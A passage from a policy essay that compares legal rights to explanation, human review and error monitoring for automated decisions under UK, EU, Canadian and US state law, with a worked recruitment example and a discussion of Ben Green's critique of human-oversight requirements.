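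In Britain, Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone using personal data. The controller must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, says that the information has to concern the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The controller should tell the person which factors contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. For Maria, who lost her Child Benefit after a trip through Dublin, that would have included the Home Office's travel records.

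The ICO distinguishes this human *intervention*, which happens after the decision and at the person's request, from human *involvement*, which happens before it. The reviewer should see all the facts the system used and consider any new evidence, so only rechecking the software's work on the old data would not be enough. The controller must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

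A month is a long time to wait when rent is due, but Article 22C does not require the agency to pay Ben in the meantime, reimburse his late fees or look for other people with the same problem. The government can add to the safeguards through regulations if Parliament approves them. It can also declare that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a future minister could widen or narrow the protection without a new Act.

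The other laws give similar rights to particular groups:

- Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. Qualified staff must supervise the response, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.
- Under the Platform Work Directive, a worker can ask for a written explanation and a review of serious decisions. The company has two weeks to reply, half the time the UK rules normally allow.
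- Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions and the main reasons for the result. It applies even if a person made the final decision, but it contains no right to a new one.
- Canadian departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision.
- Businesses in California will normally have to let people opt out of automated decisions. They can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result, and some hiring decisions have their own exception.

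Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 that would let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. They may have changed it again since, so businesses there should check the current text before planning around it.

In all of these systems, the people who benefit are mainly those who ask, so these rights do almost nothing about wrongful grants.

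### Monitoring and reporting

The law has far fewer requirements for finding errors across many decisions. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct errors in it. This duty applies whether software or a person makes the decision, so it is useful when an employer denies that its process is automated. But the duty concerns the data, and the record of Ben's £1,800 payment was accurate even though the agency misjudged what the payment meant.

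In Britain, the ICO says in its draft that controllers "should" monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. This is weaker than the "must" it uses for the safeguards themselves. The advice is sound but incomplete, because a low number of changed decisions may only mean that few people ask for a review. For recruitment, the regulator also expects regular testing and monthly reviews for bias, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

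The AI Act will require more once its high-risk duties apply. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the supplier about risks it finds. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Together, these duties give reviewers a way to reach the people who can change the software, which users of the Home Office's Helios system did not have. But the Act does not explicitly require the supplier to analyse overrides or investigate a random sample of cases that nobody has questioned.

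Article 73 requires a supplier to report a *serious incident* to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died or the incident is widespread. The term includes deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Thousands of unlawful debts would probably qualify. One wrongful refusal like Ben's might not, and it is unclear how many similar refusals it would take. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but they apply only to systems that count as high-risk, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027.

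Under the Digital Services Act, most platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But an overall indicator would not have revealed the cartoon that Meta wrongly added to its bank of banned images. The Canadian directive requires departments to monitor results on a schedule and publish their impact assessments. The Platform Work Directive requires a review, at least every two years, of how automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

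The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the best description of a complete feedback channel, but it is voluntary. It advises organisations to let users and affected people report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use this feedback when evaluating the system. It also recommends a monitoring plan that covers appeal, override, incident response and change management. It sets no deadlines or sample sizes, and NIST does not penalise companies that ignore it.

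### An applicant rejected in seconds

Suppose an employer's software gives a job applicant, Nadia, a low score. A recruiter sees a red mark beside Nadia's name and clicks "reject" after six seconds on the page. The recruiter could have opened Nadia's answers and had the authority to invite her for an interview.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes almost exactly this case. A manager can see every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red scores before rejecting those candidates. The ICO says that these rejections are solely automated. The same manager may still have a meaningful part in the decisions about green candidates, whose answers she reads.

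Employers often seem to mistake solely automated decisions for decision support. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator found that many were probably making solely automated ones. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot show what share of British employers make this mistake. Volunteers may well have been more careful than the rest.

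The finding also casts doubt on official estimates of how common automated decision-making is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and suggests that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. The true figure is higher if that involvement often lasts only six seconds.

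In Britain, Nadia should receive an explanation and be able to ask for a proper review. In the EU, the employer can reject her this way only under one of the three exceptions. It would have to show, for example, that automation was necessary for a contract, and the number of applications might not be enough to justify it. If an outside company produced the score and the recruiter relied heavily on it, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that this company may have made an automated decision too. From January 2027, a California employer would probably also fail to show human involvement, although the exception for hiring might still prevent Nadia from opting out. Canada's directive would help her only if a federal department had rejected her and the rejection counted as an administrative decision.

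In all these places she would struggle to prove what happened, because the six seconds will not appear in the rejection email. They might appear in the employer's log, which is a good reason for the ICO's advice to record how the person was involved. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

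The British employer could comply by having someone read every application or by admitting that the software decides. Suppose 700 candidates get a red score, a proper review takes ten minutes and 5% of those rejected ask for one:

| What the employer does | Recruiters' time | Allowed under Articles 22A to 22D? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "reject" after six seconds, without safeguards | About 1 hour | No |
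| Rejects automatically, with safeguards | About 6 hours | Yes, unless it uses sensitive data |
| Reviews every candidate first | About 117 hours | Yes |

Most employers would choose the six hours. That is more honest than pretending to review candidates, and candidates get a right to challenge the result. But if 70 of the 700 deserved an interview and only 10% of those 70 asked for a review, that right could help only seven of them. Properly reviewing everyone would give the employer a chance to find the other 63.

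How firmly the ICO will hold employers to its test is still uncertain. It consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and ICO's *Technology*, a list of planned guidance, gives winter 2026 for the final version. That version has apparently not appeared yet, as ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. A statutory code will follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account, whereas the guidance is not binding. Articles 22A to 22D apply in the meantime.

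### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials be free to override software, and others required that officials' involvement be meaningful.

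He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often cannot tell which is which. He also argues that the policies give governments a reason to adopt software they would otherwise have trouble defending. An agency can answer concerns about errors by promising that an official will check every case. If the official misses a mistake, the agency can blame her, although she did not choose the software and had little chance of correcting it.

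Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the oversight it proposes works in practice. The public could then examine this evidence and reject the system. Green does not want to remove people from decisions.

Defenders of oversight duties can cite the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who often compensated for wrong scores when they could see the underlying records. This is evidence against the claim that oversight always fails. It does little to weaken Green's proposal, because the county could have used this kind of evidence to justify its arrangements, while the bail judges' employers would have found it much harder to justify theirs.

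A better reply is that the law has moved towards Green's position. The ICO treats a token review as no review, so an employer gains nothing legally from a recruiter who clicks without reading. This should reduce the temptation to use her as cover. But the ICO's test covers whether the reviewer had authority, training and the relevant data, and whether she considered that data, not whether she improved the decisions. The reviewers in the earlier example, who doubled the number of wrong decisions when they looked at all 100,000 cases, might have passed it. An agency could then avoid the safeguards in Article 22C, and people would lose their rights under it because of a review that had harmed them.

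The right to be heard is less open to this criticism because the person affected can add facts, as Ben's letter from his former employer does. An official with the same file as the software may add nothing. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who supervise algorithms, so it applies less to people who contest a decision with new information. But a government can also use appeals to make a flawed system look legitimate. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging hundreds of times while the department kept sending debt notices.

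Green's remedy depends on officials providing honest evidence. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention income averaging, and a public review based on the same document might have approved the scheme. His plan would also take time, and it covers only governments, so it would not have helped Nadia. These are reasons to keep the existing rights while adding his test. Canada's published impact assessments partly meet that test, but a department can complete one without showing that its reviewers catch errors. A legislature could fix this by requiring every agency that relies on human review to publish how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they create.
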